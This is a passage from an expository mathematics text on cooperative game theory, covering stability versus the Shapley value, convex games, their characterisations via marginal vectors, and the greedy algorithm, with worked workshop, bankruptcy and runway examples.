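None of these arguments involves stability, because the axioms don't compare what a coalition receives with what it could earn on its own. Efficiency concerns only the total for everyone, symmetry compares two players, the null player axiom concerns one player, and additivity compares games. In a superadditive game, the Shapley value does give each player at least their solo worth, because a player always adds at least that much to any coalition. But a pair or larger group can receive less than it could earn on its own.

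At t = 34, the Shapley value gives B and C 8.5 + 20.5 = 29, although they could earn 31 without A. This happens because A receives 24 for making the workshop productive when C arrives first and A second, which adds 4 to A's average over the six orders. But B could do the same job better, and A adds only 3 to the pair of B and C. The core therefore limits A to 3, while the Shapley value gives A 5. At t = 46 and t = 61, the Shapley value is in the core because A adds more to the other two.

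Serrano describes a bargaining procedure, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, in which B and C expect only 29 between them, although they could get 31 without A. In its simplest version, a randomly chosen player proposes a split, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the others start again. The proposer therefore offers the others just what they could expect after a refusal. If A proposes, B and C could expect 15.5 each without A, so A offers them that and keeps 3. If B proposes, A and C get 12 each and B keeps 10. If C proposes, A and B would have nothing to share after a refusal, so C keeps all 34. On average, A gets 5, B gets 8.5 and C gets 20.5. B and C end up with less than 31 because the procedure gives them no chance to leave together, and if they could, they would have no reason to take part.

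The three-player glove game, in which only player 1 has a left glove, shows a sharper conflict. Player 1 adds 1 unless they arrive first, which happens in a third of the orders. Player 2 adds 1 only when arriving after player 1 and before player 3, which happens in one of the six orders. The Shapley value is therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), while the core contains only (1, 0, 0). Under the Shapley value, players 1 and 2 together receive 5/6, but they could earn 1 on their own.

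The glove game is the sum of the unanimity games on players 1 and 2 and on players 1 and 3, minus the unanimity game on all three. In each of these three games, the axioms give an equal split among the members, which is stable. By additivity, the glove game then gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 to player 1 and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 to each of the others, but this split is not stable. A symmetric and efficient rule that always chooses a core split therefore cannot be additive.

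People can disagree about which of the two glove splits is fairer. The core gives players 2 and 3 nothing, which is what they would get by competing with each other, while the Shapley value gives each of them credit for the cases in which the other is absent. In practice, the conflict between the core and the Shapley value can involve much smaller amounts. Young and colleagues calculated what each of six clusters of Swedish towns would pay for a joint water supply they had considered. The clusters around Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could supply themselves for 27.26 million kronor, but under the Shapley value they would pay 27.69 million, or 430,000 more. Young and colleagues count this as a failure of fairness as well as of incentives, because a group that pays more than its own cost is subsidising the others.

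When the core is empty, every rule leaves some group with a reason to object, but the Shapley value can still describe how strong each player's position is. Serrano applies it to a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes win. If one party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each, no split is stable. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth out of six, so its value is 1/3, close to its share of seats. If two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, each small party has a value of 1/10, ten times its share of seats, because the two large parties compete for its vote.

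### Stability against rewards for improvement

Young showed in 1985 that no rule can always choose a stable split when one exists and also satisfy coalitional monotonicity, one of the Shapley value's most attractive features. Coalitional monotonicity means that if the worth of one coalition rises and no other worth changes, no member of that coalition receives less. The Shapley value has this property because when v(S) rises, each member of S adds more to the rest of S, and none of their other marginal contributions changes.

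Young proved that with five or more players, no rule can be coalitionally monotonic and also choose a core split whenever the core is non-empty. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, reduced the number to four. They also showed that with three players infinitely many rules meet both conditions, so four is the smallest possible number.

Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, give a short proof for four players. In its simplest case, players 1 and 2 have left gloves, players 3 and 4 have right gloves, and each matched pair is worth 1. In any core split, a left-glove player and a right-glove player must together receive exactly 1, because each of the two pairs must get at least 1 and there is only 2 to divide.

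Now suppose that players 1, 2 and 3 can now earn 2 without player 4, and no other worth changes. The whole group still earns 2, so player 4 must get 0 in any core allocation. Player 4 and either player 1 or player 2 can still earn 1 together, so each of those two must get at least 1. That leaves nothing for player 3. Player 3 belongs to the coalition whose worth rose, so a monotonic rule cannot have given player 3 more than 0 in the original game.

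The same argument applies if players 1, 3 and 4 improve instead. Player 2 is then dispensable, players 3 and 4 must get 1 each, and nothing is left for player 1. So player 1 cannot have received more than 0 in the original game. But a core split must give players 1 and 3 a total of 1, because they have a matched pair, so no rule can meet both requirements. The result also holds for more than four players, because one can add players who contribute nothing, and they get nothing in any core split.

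The Shapley value gives each of the four players 1/2 in the original game. After players 1, 2 and 3 improve, each of them gets 7/12 and player 4 gets 1/4. All three gain, but the split is not stable, because players 1 and 4 together receive 10/12 but could earn 1 as a pair.

Izquierdo and Rafels show that the conflict remains even if a rule may return several core splits instead of one, so the least core fails, as the nucleolus does. They quote the game theorist Michael Maschler as saying that anyone who insists on a single split in the core has to accept some perverse changes in pay, while anyone who needs monotonicity for incentives will sometimes have to go outside the core.

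Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, found the same difficulty in banking. A bank that sets aside capital against losses has to divide the requirement among its divisions, whose risks partly cancel out. They prove that no method can always satisfy both the core conditions and strong monotonicity when the bank uses a coherent measure of risk, a standard type under which merging two portfolios never increases the total risk. With any method, either some group of divisions may need less capital on its own than it is assigned, or a division may be assigned more capital after improving its contribution to every group.

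A weaker kind of monotonicity is compatible with the core. It requires only that nobody receive less when v(N), the worth of the full group, rises and nothing else changes. This matters when players agree on a rule before they know the total, as with a construction project that may overrun its budget. *Aggregate monotonic stable single-valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that, for any number of players, some rule has this property, always chooses a core split when one exists, and treats symmetric players alike. The nucleolus lacks the monotonicity property, and Young and colleagues consider this a drawback when sharing the cost of waterworks. According to *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010), a variant of the nucleolus that measures each coalition's margin per member does have the property.

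The impossibility proofs depend on games like the four-player glove market, where a second left glove is worth less once the first has been paired with a right glove. Arin notes that for convex games, the Shapley value is both coalitionally monotonic and always in the core.

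## Convex games: newcomers add more to larger groups

In a convex game, no player ever adds less to a large coalition than to a smaller coalition inside it. In symbols, if S is part of T and player i belongs to neither, then

v(S with i) − v(S) ≤ v(T with i) − v(T).

For example, suppose a coalition's worth is the square of its number of members, so that coalitions of one, two, three and four members are worth 1, 4, 9 and 16. The first member adds 1, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7, so the game is convex. Sonthalia, Seigal and Montúfar (2023) note in *Supermodular Rank* that a game is convex whenever worth is a convex function of size, meaning that the function's graph never gets less steep from left to right. Shapley proved the main results about convex games in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), a RAND Corporation memorandum, and the journal article followed in 1971.

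The other common definition compares two coalitions that may overlap:

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T).

Here S∪T contains everyone who belongs to S or T, and S∩T contains only the members they share. In a convex game, the larger group S∪T and the smaller group S∩T earn at least as much in total as S and T do. For example, if S consists of players 1 and 2, and T of players 2 and 3, then all three players together plus player 2 alone earn at least as much as the two pairs. Player 2 appears twice on each side and the others once, so the inequality compares two ways of grouping the same players.

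### Why the two definitions agree

Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, proves the equivalence in a few lines. Suppose that the inequality for overlapping coalitions always holds. Take a coalition S inside a larger coalition T, and a player i outside T. Apply the inequality to the two coalitions "S with i" and T. Their union is T with i, and their common members are S, so

v(S with i) + v(T) ≤ v(T with i) + v(S).

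Moving v(S) to the left and v(T) to the right gives the inequality for marginal contributions.

For the other direction, suppose that marginal contributions never fall as a coalition grows, and take any two coalitions S and T. Let the members of S who are not in T join two groups, one person at a time and in the same order. One group starts as S∩T and ends as S. The other starts as T and ends as S∪T. At every step the group that started as T contains the other group, so the newcomer adds at least as much to it. Adding up the steps gives

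v(S) − v(S∩T) ≤ v(S∪T) − v(T),

which is the inequality for overlapping coalitions with its terms rearranged.

### Checking two players at a time

To test a game for convexity, it is enough to look at pairs of players. For every pair i and j, and every coalition S that contains neither, check that

v(S with i) + v(S with j) ≤ v(S with i and j) + v(S).

This means i adds at least as much to S when j is already there. Any larger coalition T that contains S can be built by adding members to S one at a time. If i's contribution doesn't fall at any step, i adds at least as much to T as to S.

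In the workshop game, A and C together earn 24, B and C earn 31, all three earn t, and the other coalitions earn nothing. Convexity requires six inequalities to hold.

| Two players who join | Already there | Inequality | Holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | nobody | 0 + 0 ≤ 0 + 0 | always |
| A and C | nobody | 0 + 0 ≤ 24 + 0 | always |
| B and C | nobody | 0 + 0 ≤ 31 + 0 | always |
| B and C | A | 0 + 24 ≤ t + 0 | t is at least 24 |
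| A and C | B | 0 + 31 ≤ t + 0 | t is at least 31 |
| A and B | C | 24 + 31 ≤ t + 0 | t is at least 55 |

The game is therefore convex exactly when t is at least 55. Below 55, each craftsman adds less when the other is present. At t = 46, for example, A adds 24 to C alone but only 15 to B and C together. At t = 55, A adds 24 in both cases, and B adds 31 with or without A. Above 55, each craftsman adds more when the other is present. The Shapley value is already in the core at t = 46, so a game does not have to be convex for its Shapley value to be in the core.

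With n players there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each of the other n − 2 players may or may not belong to S, so the test has n(n−1)/2 × 2^(n−2) inequalities. That is 6 for three players, 24 for four and about 50 million for twenty. Comparing every coalition with every other would take about 550 billion inequalities for twenty players. The pairwise inequalities are exactly the ones that cannot be dropped, a result that Grabisch and Kroupa (2018), in *The cone of supermodular games on finite distributive lattices*, credit to Kuipers and colleagues. For example, the workshop game at t = 46 satisfies five of its six inequalities but isn't convex.

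A game with randomly chosen worths is almost never convex, because convexity requires so many inequalities to hold. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that convex games make up at most a fraction 0.85^(2^n) of all games with n players, which for ten players is less than one in 10^72. But in applications, worths come from problems involving debts, queues or runways, whose structure often guarantees that all the inequalities hold.

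### A stronger condition than superadditivity

If S and T have no common member, then S∩T is empty and worth 0, so the convexity inequality becomes v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T). Every convex game is therefore superadditive. The converse is false, since the workshop game is superadditive from t = 31 but convex only from t = 55.

Superadditivity compares only groups with no members in common, which could operate at the same time. Convexity also compares groups that share a member. In the workshop game, C cannot work all day with A and all day with B, but convexity still requires the three together to earn at least 55, as much as if C could do both.

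Convexity is a stronger requirement than superadditivity or a non-empty core. In a game where three players earn nothing alone and 1 in any pair, the game is superadditive if all three together earn at least 1, has a non-empty core if they earn at least 3/2 (half the sum of the pairs' worths), and is convex only if they earn at least 2. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) uses the game with a total of 3/2 to show that a superadditive game can have a core without being convex. The core of that game contains only the equal split.

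Several earlier examples also fail the test. In the glove market with one left glove and two right gloves, each of the two possible matched pairs can earn 1, for a total of 2, but the whole group can earn only 1 and the owner of the left glove can earn 0 alone. On the lecture tour, New York and Boston save 120 together and Boston and Chicago save 90, for a total of 210, but all three save only 180.

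A game is strictly convex if the inequality for overlapping coalitions is strict whenever neither coalition contains the other. Each player's contribution then rises every time the coalition grows. For example, the game in which a coalition's worth is the square of its size is strictly convex. An additive game is convex but not strictly convex, since contributions never change. The workshop game is not strictly convex for any t, because A adds nothing to the empty coalition or to B. If A and B could earn even 1 together without C, it would be strictly convex for every t above 55.

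### Supermodular functions and polymatroids

A function that assigns a number to every subset of some set is called supermodular if it satisfies the inequality for overlapping coalitions, so a convex game is a supermodular function whose value for the empty set is 0. Submodular functions satisfy the reverse inequality and describe diminishing returns. For example, a second sensor whose readings partly repeat the first's adds fewer new bits than it records.

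Submodular functions are central to combinatorial optimisation, the study of choosing the best option from a finite but very large set. In 1970 Jack Edmonds published a theory of geometric objects called polymatroids, and Shapley's 1971 article cites this work. For a submodular function f that is 0 for the empty set and never falls as the set grows, the polymatroid consists of all ways to give each player a non-negative number so that the total for every coalition S is at most f(S).

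The core sets minimum payoffs for coalitions, while a polymatroid sets maximums, but one can convert between them. In the core, a coalition can receive at most what it adds to everyone else, just as a single player can:

f(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

A split of v(N) is in the core exactly when no coalition S receives more than f(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), the total value minus what the players outside S can earn on their own. If v is supermodular, then f is submodular, because taking complements keeps the direction of the inequality and the minus sign reverses it.

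Subtracting players' solo worths always gives a game in which single players earn nothing. In such a game, f never falls as the coalition grows, and the core of a convex game is the base polytope of the polymatroid, the set of its points whose coordinates add up to v(N). If some players would lose money alone, payoffs may be negative, and the corresponding object is an extended polymatroid, as *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) notes. Theorems and algorithms for polymatroids therefore also apply to the cores of convex games.

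The word "convex" can cause confusion because researchers in optimisation usually compare submodular functions, not supermodular ones, to convex functions. They do so because computers can minimise both submodular and convex functions efficiently.

### Dividing a bankrupt estate

*Cores of 3-distant convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) lists three well-known kinds of convex game, namely bankruptcy, airport and sequencing games. A bankruptcy game arises when creditors claim more than a debtor's estate contains. Suppose the estate is 200, and creditors 1, 2 and 3 claim 100, 200 and 300. A group of creditors can cautiously count on whatever remains after the other creditors are paid in full, or 0 if nothing remains. Creditors 2 and 3 can therefore count on 200 − 100 = 100. All three together can count on 200, and every other coalition can count on nothing.

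| Creditor | Claim | Joining nobody | Joining one other | Joining both others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 with 2, 0 with 3 | 100 | 33⅓ |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 0 with 1, 100 with 3 | 200 | 83⅓ |
| 3 | 300 | 0 | 0 with 1, 100 with 2 | 200 | 83⅓ |

No contribution falls as the coalition grows, so this game is convex. Such games are convex for any estate and any claims. A group's balance is the estate minus the outsiders' claims, and it may be negative. When a creditor joins, the balance rises by that creditor's claim, but only the part of the rise above zero adds to the group's worth. A larger group starts with a higher balance, so at least as much of the rise is above zero.

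The Shapley value here is each creditor's average payment over all possible orders of arrival, if each receives their full claim on arrival until the money runs out. Creditor 1 gets 100 by arriving first and nothing otherwise, because either of the others would empty the estate. Since creditor 1 comes first in a third of the orders, the average is 33⅓. Each of the other two gets 200 by arriving first and 100 by arriving second after creditor 1, for an average of 83⅓.

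Creditors 2 and 3 receive the same amount because a claim larger than the estate has the same effect as a claim equal to it. Someone who thinks creditor 3 should receive more than creditor 2 may prefer to divide the estate in proportion to the claims, which gives 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. Both splits are in the core, which only requires that nobody pay in and that creditor 1 get no more than 100. For the same estate and claims, the Talmud awards 50, 75 and 75. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that this split is the nucleolus.

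### Sharing the cost of a runway

Three airlines with planes of different sizes need a runway. A runway long enough for airline 1 costs 6, one for airline 2 costs 10, and one for airline 3 costs 13. A group S of airlines needs only one runway, long enough for its largest plane, so its cost c(S) is the highest individual cost among its members.

Submodularity is the condition on costs that corresponds to convexity. Schulz and Uhan (2013) explain in *Approximating the Least Core Value and Least Core of Cooperative Games* that, under submodularity, the cost of adding a player never rises as the group gets larger, which makes a large group more attractive. Runway costs always have this property. For any two groups S and T, suppose the largest plane in either group belongs to S. Then S∪T needs the same runway as S, and S∩T needs a runway no longer than T's, so c(S∪T) + c(S∩T) is at most c(S) +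 c(T).

We can find the Shapley value by dividing the runway into three stretches. All three airlines use the first stretch, which costs 6. Airlines 2 and 3 use the second, which costs 4 more, and only airline 3 uses the last, which costs another 3. Each stretch is a cost game in which its users are symmetric and the other airlines are null players. By the axioms, the users of each stretch therefore split its cost equally, and by additivity each airline's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

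| Stretch | Cost | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Last | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

No group pays more than its own runway would cost. Airlines 1 and 2 pay 6 instead of 10, airlines 1 and 3 pay 9 instead of 13, and airlines 2 and 3 pay 11 instead of 13. The calculation stays easy with hundreds of planes, because it depends only on the cost and number of users of each stretch.

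### Queues and other convex games

In a sequencing game, customers waiting for a single machine can save money by changing places. Suppose three customers each need an hour of work and have costs of 1, 2 and 4 per hour until their jobs are finished. If the machine serves them in that order, their costs total 1 + 4 + 12 = 17. Serving them in reverse order would reduce the total to 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. Under the usual rules, members of a group can swap places only if no outsider stands between them. Customers 1 and 2 can then save 1, customers 2 and 3 can save 2, customers 1 and 3 can save nothing without customer 2, and all three can save 6.

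The dividends in this game are 1 for customers 1 and 2, 2 for customers 2 and 3, and 3 for the full group. A game is always convex if no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend. A unanimity game is convex because a player adds something only when all the other required members are present. Sums and positive multiples of convex games are also convex. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (2022) calls games without any negative dividends positive games.

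Some convex games have negative dividends too. On the runway, airlines 1 and 2 save 6 by sharing, as do airlines 1 and 3, while airlines 2 and 3 save 10 and all three save 16. The dividend of the full group is 16 − (6 + 6 + 10) = −6, but the game is convex.

Whether Shapley's example of a landlord and peasants is convex depends on how much each additional peasant adds to the harvest. With crops of 6, 10 and 12 for one, two and three peasants, each peasant adds less than the one before, so the game isn't convex. If the crops were 6, 14 and 24, perhaps because larger teams could dig irrigation channels, the peasants would add 6, 8 and 10, and the game would be convex.

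### When contributions shrink as groups grow

In the opposite case, a player never adds more to a large coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Such a game has a non-empty core only if it is additive.

To prove this, let the players arrive in any order. Players here never add more to a larger group than to a smaller one, so each adds at most what they would add by arriving first, which is their solo worth. So v(N) is at most the sum of the solo worths. But a split in the core gives every player at least their solo worth, so v(N) must also be at least that sum. The two are therefore equal, and every player adds exactly their solo worth in every order. The members of any coalition S can arrive first, so v(S) is the sum of their solo worths, which means the game is additive.

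Schulz and Uhan point to congestion as a common cause. Suppose several people each have a one-hour job for the same machine, and each person's cost is the number of hours until their job is done. One person has a cost of 1, two have a total cost of 1 + 2 = 3, and three have 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. With a machine each, the three would have a total cost of only 3, so no division of the 6 can persuade them all to share. A regulator who still wants them to share, for instance because each extra machine pollutes, could charge a penalty for leaving equal to the least core value.

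Many partnerships survive diminishing returns because forming a group often brings a gain at first, and contributions shrink only later. Leng, Luo and Liang (2020), in *Multi-Player Allocations in the Presence of Diminishing Marginal Contributions*, study games in which a player's contribution to a non-empty group falls as the group grows, but never below what the player earns alone. They prove that the core is non-empty exactly when the players' contributions to the full group add up to at least v(N). The game where each pair earns 3/4 and all three players together earn 1 fails this test, since each player adds only 1/4 to the other two.

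One application is group buying, where shops order jointly to get a lower price. The unit price is a base price plus d/q^e, where q is the number of units ordered, d sets the size of the discount, and e sets how steeply the price falls. Suppose d = 100 and three shops each want one unit. The base price cancels out of the savings.

| Steepness e | Saving by two shops | Saving by three shops | A shop adds to one other | A shop adds to two others |
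|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6 | 126.8 | 58.6 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 129.3 | 242.3 | 129.3 | 113.0 |

The game is convex for e between 0 and 1. When e is above 1, two shops have already secured most of the discount, so a third adds less than the second did, and the game is no longer convex. Leng and colleagues show that the core is still non-empty then. They cite research that fitted the formula to 66 real discount schedules and found values of e from −1 to 1.6, so both kinds of game can occur in practice.

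### A fixed cost of working together

Coordination costs can also make a convex game non-convex. Bando and colleagues start with any convex game and charge every coalition of two or more players a fixed cost c to coordinate. In the workshop game at t = 61 with c = 3, A and C then earn 21, B and C earn 28, and all three earn 58. A and B, who earned nothing together before the cost, now lose 3. B therefore adds 0 to the empty coalition but −3 to A, so the game is no longer convex. It isn't even superadditive, since A and B do better apart.

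The convexity condition can fail only for two single players, because they pay nothing apart and c together. Two overlapping coalitions, each with members the other lacks, pay c twice, and their union and intersection together pay it at most twice. A single player and a larger group pay c once whether or not they merge. Because only pairs of single players can violate the condition, the core remains non-empty as long as all the players together earn at least the sum of their solo worths.

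The fixed cost breaks convexity only when a group has to pay it even if its members would rather work alone. If single players had to pay it too, as with a licence fee that every business owes, the game would stay convex, because two separate groups would pay twice and a merged group only once. The game also stays convex if the members of a coalition can work separately whenever coordination costs more than it brings in. In the workshop, A and B would then not coordinate, and their worth would return to 0. The six inequalities would hold again, because A and C's 21 and B and C's 28 add up to 49, less than the 58 that all three earn.

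## Why the Shapley value of a convex game is in the core

Shapley's proof first shows that, in a convex game, paying each player what they add to the group when they arrive gives a stable split for any order of arrival. The Shapley value is the average of these splits over all orders. An average of stable splits is stable in any game, convex or not, so the Shapley value is stable too.

### One order of arrival

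Let the players of a convex game enter the room in any order, and number them 1, 2, ..., n as they come. The marginal vector for this order pays player k

x_k = v({1, ..., k}) − v({1, ..., k−1}).

As in any game, these payments add up to v(N).

The members of any coalition S together receive at least v(S). Suppose they also enter a second room, without the other players, in the same order and under the same payment rule. Their payments there add up to v(S). Each member k of S joins only the earlier arrivals from S in the second room, but joins those same players and possibly others in the main room. By convexity, k adds at least as much in the main room, so the payments to S there add up to at least v(S).

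This comparison, which Oyama writes as a single chain of sums, is the only step that uses convexity. In the workshop game, take the order C, A, B and the coalition of B and C. At t = 61, C receives 0 in either room, while B receives 61 − 24 = 37 in the main room and 31 in the second. Together B and C get 37, more than the 31 they can earn without A. At t = 34 the game is not convex and the comparison fails. B adds only 10 to C and A but would add 31 to C alone, so B and C together get 10 and would earn more by leaving.

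### The average of all the orders

In any game, convex or not, an average of stable splits is stable, because a coalition that gets at least its worth in every split also gets at least its worth on average.

At t = 61, the six orders of arrival give the following payments to each player and each pair.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 61 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
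| A, C, B | 0 | 37 | 24 | 37 | 24 | 61 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 61 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 0 | 31 | 30 | 61 | 31 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 37 | 0 | 61 | 24 | 37 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 31 | 0 | 61 | 30 | 31 |
| Average | 14 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 43.5 | 47 |
| Worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 31 |

In every order, each coalition gets at least its worth, and often exactly its worth. The Shapley value, which is the average over all the orders, gives every coalition except the full group more than its worth. The smallest margin is 14, which is how much more A gets than by working alone. B and C together get 16 more than they could earn without A, and A and C together get 19.5 more than they could earn without B.

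The argument also works if some orders have more weight than others. Equal weights make the average the Shapley value, but its stability does not depend on them.

### The corners of the core

A corner of the core is a stable split that does not lie halfway between two other stable splits. At t = 61 the core is a pentagon with corners (0, 0, 61), (0, 37, 24), (24, 37, 0), (30, 31, 0) and (30, 0, 31). These are the marginal vectors in the table. Shapley proved that in every convex game the corners of the core are exactly the marginal vectors. For games in general there is no such description, as *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) points out. At t = 34, for instance, (3, 10, 21) is a corner of the core but not a marginal vector.

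Half of the proof shows that a marginal vector in the core must be a corner of the core. Let x be the marginal vector for the order 1, 2, ..., n. Under x, the coalitions {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ..., N each receive exactly their worth. Suppose x lay halfway between two stable splits y and z. Both give player 1 at least v({1}), and their average is exactly v({1}), so both give exactly v({1}). The same reasoning fixes the total for each later coalition in the sequence. These totals determine every payoff by subtraction, so y and z both equal x, and x is a corner.

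It remains to show that there are no other corners, and this takes convexity again. Call a coalition tight at x if it receives exactly its worth. If S and T are tight at a stable split x of a convex game, then so are S∪T and S∩T, because

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) ≤ x(S∪T) + x(S∩T) = x(S) + x(T) = v(S) + v(T).

The two ends are equal, so nothing in between can be a strict inequality.

Now let x be a corner, and take the longest chain of tight coalitions that starts with the empty set and ends with N, each coalition lying inside the next. If every step adds a single player, then x pays each player what they add on arrival, and x is a marginal vector. Suppose instead that the step from some coalition P to the next one, Q, adds at least two players, including i and j. There are two possibilities:

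- Some tight coalition T contains one of the two players, say i, but not j. Then (P∪T)∩Q is tight. It contains P and i but not j, so it fits strictly between P and Q, and the chain was not the longest.
- Every tight coalition contains both i and j or neither. Then i can pay j a small sum, or j can pay i, without pushing any coalition below its worth, since every coalition that contains just one of them has something to spare. But x lies halfway between the two resulting splits, so it is not a corner.

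Both possibilities contradict what we assumed, so every step adds a single player.

Each edge of the core joins the payoffs from two arrival orders that differ by swapping two consecutive players. The swap doesn't change what anyone else adds, so money moves only between those two. Going from the order C, A, B to C, B, A moves 6 from B to A. In a convex game, the player who moves back in the order never loses. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* (2014) shows that the cores of convex games are essentially the same objects as generalized permutohedra, which geometers define as shapes whose neighbouring corners differ only by a transfer between two coordinates. The classic permutohedron is the core of the game in which a coalition's worth is the square of its size. With three players its corners are the six arrangements of 1, 3 and 5, and with four players they are the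 24 arrangements of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

### When two orders lead to the same corner

In the 1965 memorandum Shapley described the value of a convex game as the centre of gravity of the corners of the core. When every order of arrival leads to a different corner, this is the unweighted average of the corners. Kuipers, Vermeulen and Voorneveld (2010), in *A generalization of the Shapley-Ichiishi result*, credit Shapley with the result that, in a strictly convex game, the only tight coalitions at each marginal vector are those formed as the players arrived. The order can therefore be recovered from the corner, so different orders lead to different corners.

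The workshop game is not strictly convex. At t = 61, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C both lead to (0, 0, 61), since A and B earn nothing until C arrives. The Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the corners when that corner is counted twice, once for each order. If we counted each of the five corners once, the average would be (16.8, 21, 23.2) instead of (14, 17.5, 29.5), and C's share would be 6.3 lower.

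Counting each corner once would also make the division of earnings jump. At t = 55, the orders C, A, B and C, B, A both lead to (24, 31, 0), so the core has four corners, and their average is (12, 15.5, 27.5). If t rises by a cent, that corner splits into two corners a cent apart, and the average of the five corners is about (14.4, 18.6, 22). C would lose about 5.5 because the workshop had earned a cent more. Counting by orders of arrival avoids this, since that corner already counted twice before it split, once for each order.

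The double weight also has a geometric meaning. Suppose the core is drawn inside an equilateral triangle whose corners represent giving everything to A, to B or to C. The pentagon's external angle, the angle through which its edge turns at a corner, is 120 degrees at (0, 0, 61) and 60 degrees at each of the other four corners. *A note on external angles of the core of convex TU games* (Pechersky, 2015) proves that this angle is always proportional to the number of marginal vectors that land on the corner. The average of the corners weighted by external angle is called the Steiner point. So the Shapley value of a convex game is the Steiner point of its core, as *The Shapley value of TU games* (Pechersky, 2012) showed, and it can be found from a drawing of the core without considering orders of arrival.

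The weights on the core's corners can matter a lot, as in the bankruptcy example with an estate of 200 and claims of 100, 200 and 300. The core has four corners: (100, 100, 0), (100, 0, 100), (0, 200, 0) and (0, 0, 200). One order of arrival leads to each of the first two, and two orders lead to each of the last two. Averaging over the six orders gives the Shapley value, (33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓). Averaging the four corners with equal weight gives (50, 75, 75), which happens to be the Talmud's division.

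### Why only convex games have this property

Ichiishi (1981), in *Super-modularity*, proved that if all of a game's marginal vectors are in the core, the game is convex. A game is therefore convex if and only if every order of arrival gives a stable split, a result known as the Shapley–Ichiishi theorem.

The proof of this converse takes only a few lines in the version by van Velzen, Hamers and Norde (2003), in *Characterizing Convexity of Games using Marginal Vectors*. Take any coalition S and two players i and j outside it. Let the members of S arrive first, then i, then j, then everyone else. The members of S receive v(S) between them, and j receives v(S with i and j) − v(S with i). If this split is in the core, S and j together must receive at least what they could earn on their own:

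v(S) + v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) ≥ v(S with j).

Rearranging this gives the convexity inequality for i and j. Since S, i and j were arbitrary, all the pairwise inequalities hold, and together they imply that the game is convex.

At t = 46, the workshop game violates only the pairwise inequality in which A and B join C, and exactly two orders give marginal vectors outside the core. The order C, A, B gives (24, 22, 0), so B and C together get 22 when they could earn 31 on their own. The order C, B, A gives (15, 31, 0), so A and C together get 15 when they could earn 24. The other four marginal vectors are in the core, and so is the average of all six, (9, 12.5, 24.5).

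Each order of arrival tests one inequality for each pair of consecutive arrivals, so with n players it tests n − 1 inequalities. A given inequality appears in many orders, so it isn't necessary to check every order. For three players, the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are enough. More generally, Rafels and Ybern proved in 1995 that half of all orders suffice, namely those reachable from a given order by an even number of swaps between neighbours. Van Velzen and colleagues then found the smallest number of orders that suffices when n is odd. It is 30 of the 120 orders for five players and 1,260 of the 362,880 orders for nine.

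*Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (2026) relaxes convexity and proves that every game that meets the weaker condition has at least one marginal vector in its core. This shows that the core is not empty, but it does not guarantee that the core contains the Shapley value, which averages all the marginal vectors, including any outside the core.

### The greedy algorithm

The title of Ichiishi's article continues with "Applications to convex games and to the greedy algorithm for LP" (linear programming). A greedy algorithm takes the best available option at each step and never revises a choice. This usually leads to mistakes because an early choice can rule out better ones later, but the greedy algorithm always finds an optimum for a linear program over the core of a convex game.

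Suppose an official has to divide the 61 from the workshop and may choose any stable split. The official considers A the neediest and C the least needy, and so counts each unit paid to A as 3 points, to B as 2 and to C as 1. The greedy choice is to give A the most the core allows, 30, and then B the most still possible, 31, which leaves 0 for C. This split scores 90 + 62 = 152 points. It is also the marginal vector for the order C, B, A, in which players arrive from the fewest points per unit to the most.

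To see that no stable split does better, rewrite the score in terms of coalitions:

3x_A + 2x_B + x_C = 3x(N) − x({B, C}) − x({C}).

The total x(N) is 61. In any stable split, B and C together get at least 31 and C alone gets at least 0, so the score is at most 3 × 61 − 31 − 0 = 152. The marginal vector for the order C, B, A reaches this bound because it gives {B, C} and {C} exactly their worth.

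The same rewriting works for any number of players. Number them from the lowest score w_1 to the highest score w_n. Then the score of a split x is

w_n x(N) − Σ (w_{k+1} − w_k) x({1, ..., k}),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. None of the differences w_{k+1} − w_k is negative, so the score is highest when the coalitions {1, ..., k} get as little as possible. The marginal vector for the order 1, 2, ..., n gives each of them exactly its worth. No stable split of any game can therefore score more than this marginal vector. In a convex game the marginal vector is itself stable, so it is the best choice.

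Without convexity, the bound may not be attainable. At t = 46, the same order gives (15, 31, 0), which scores 107, but A and C would reject this split. The best stable split is (15, 22, 9), which scores 98.

With 20 players, a split has to satisfy more than a million coalitions, but in a convex game the greedy method only requires the official to rank the players and look up 20 worths. Jack Edmonds developed this method for polymatroids. Madiman notes that the theories of polymatroids and convex games developed side by side in the mid-1960s and stimulated each other.

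### The Weber set

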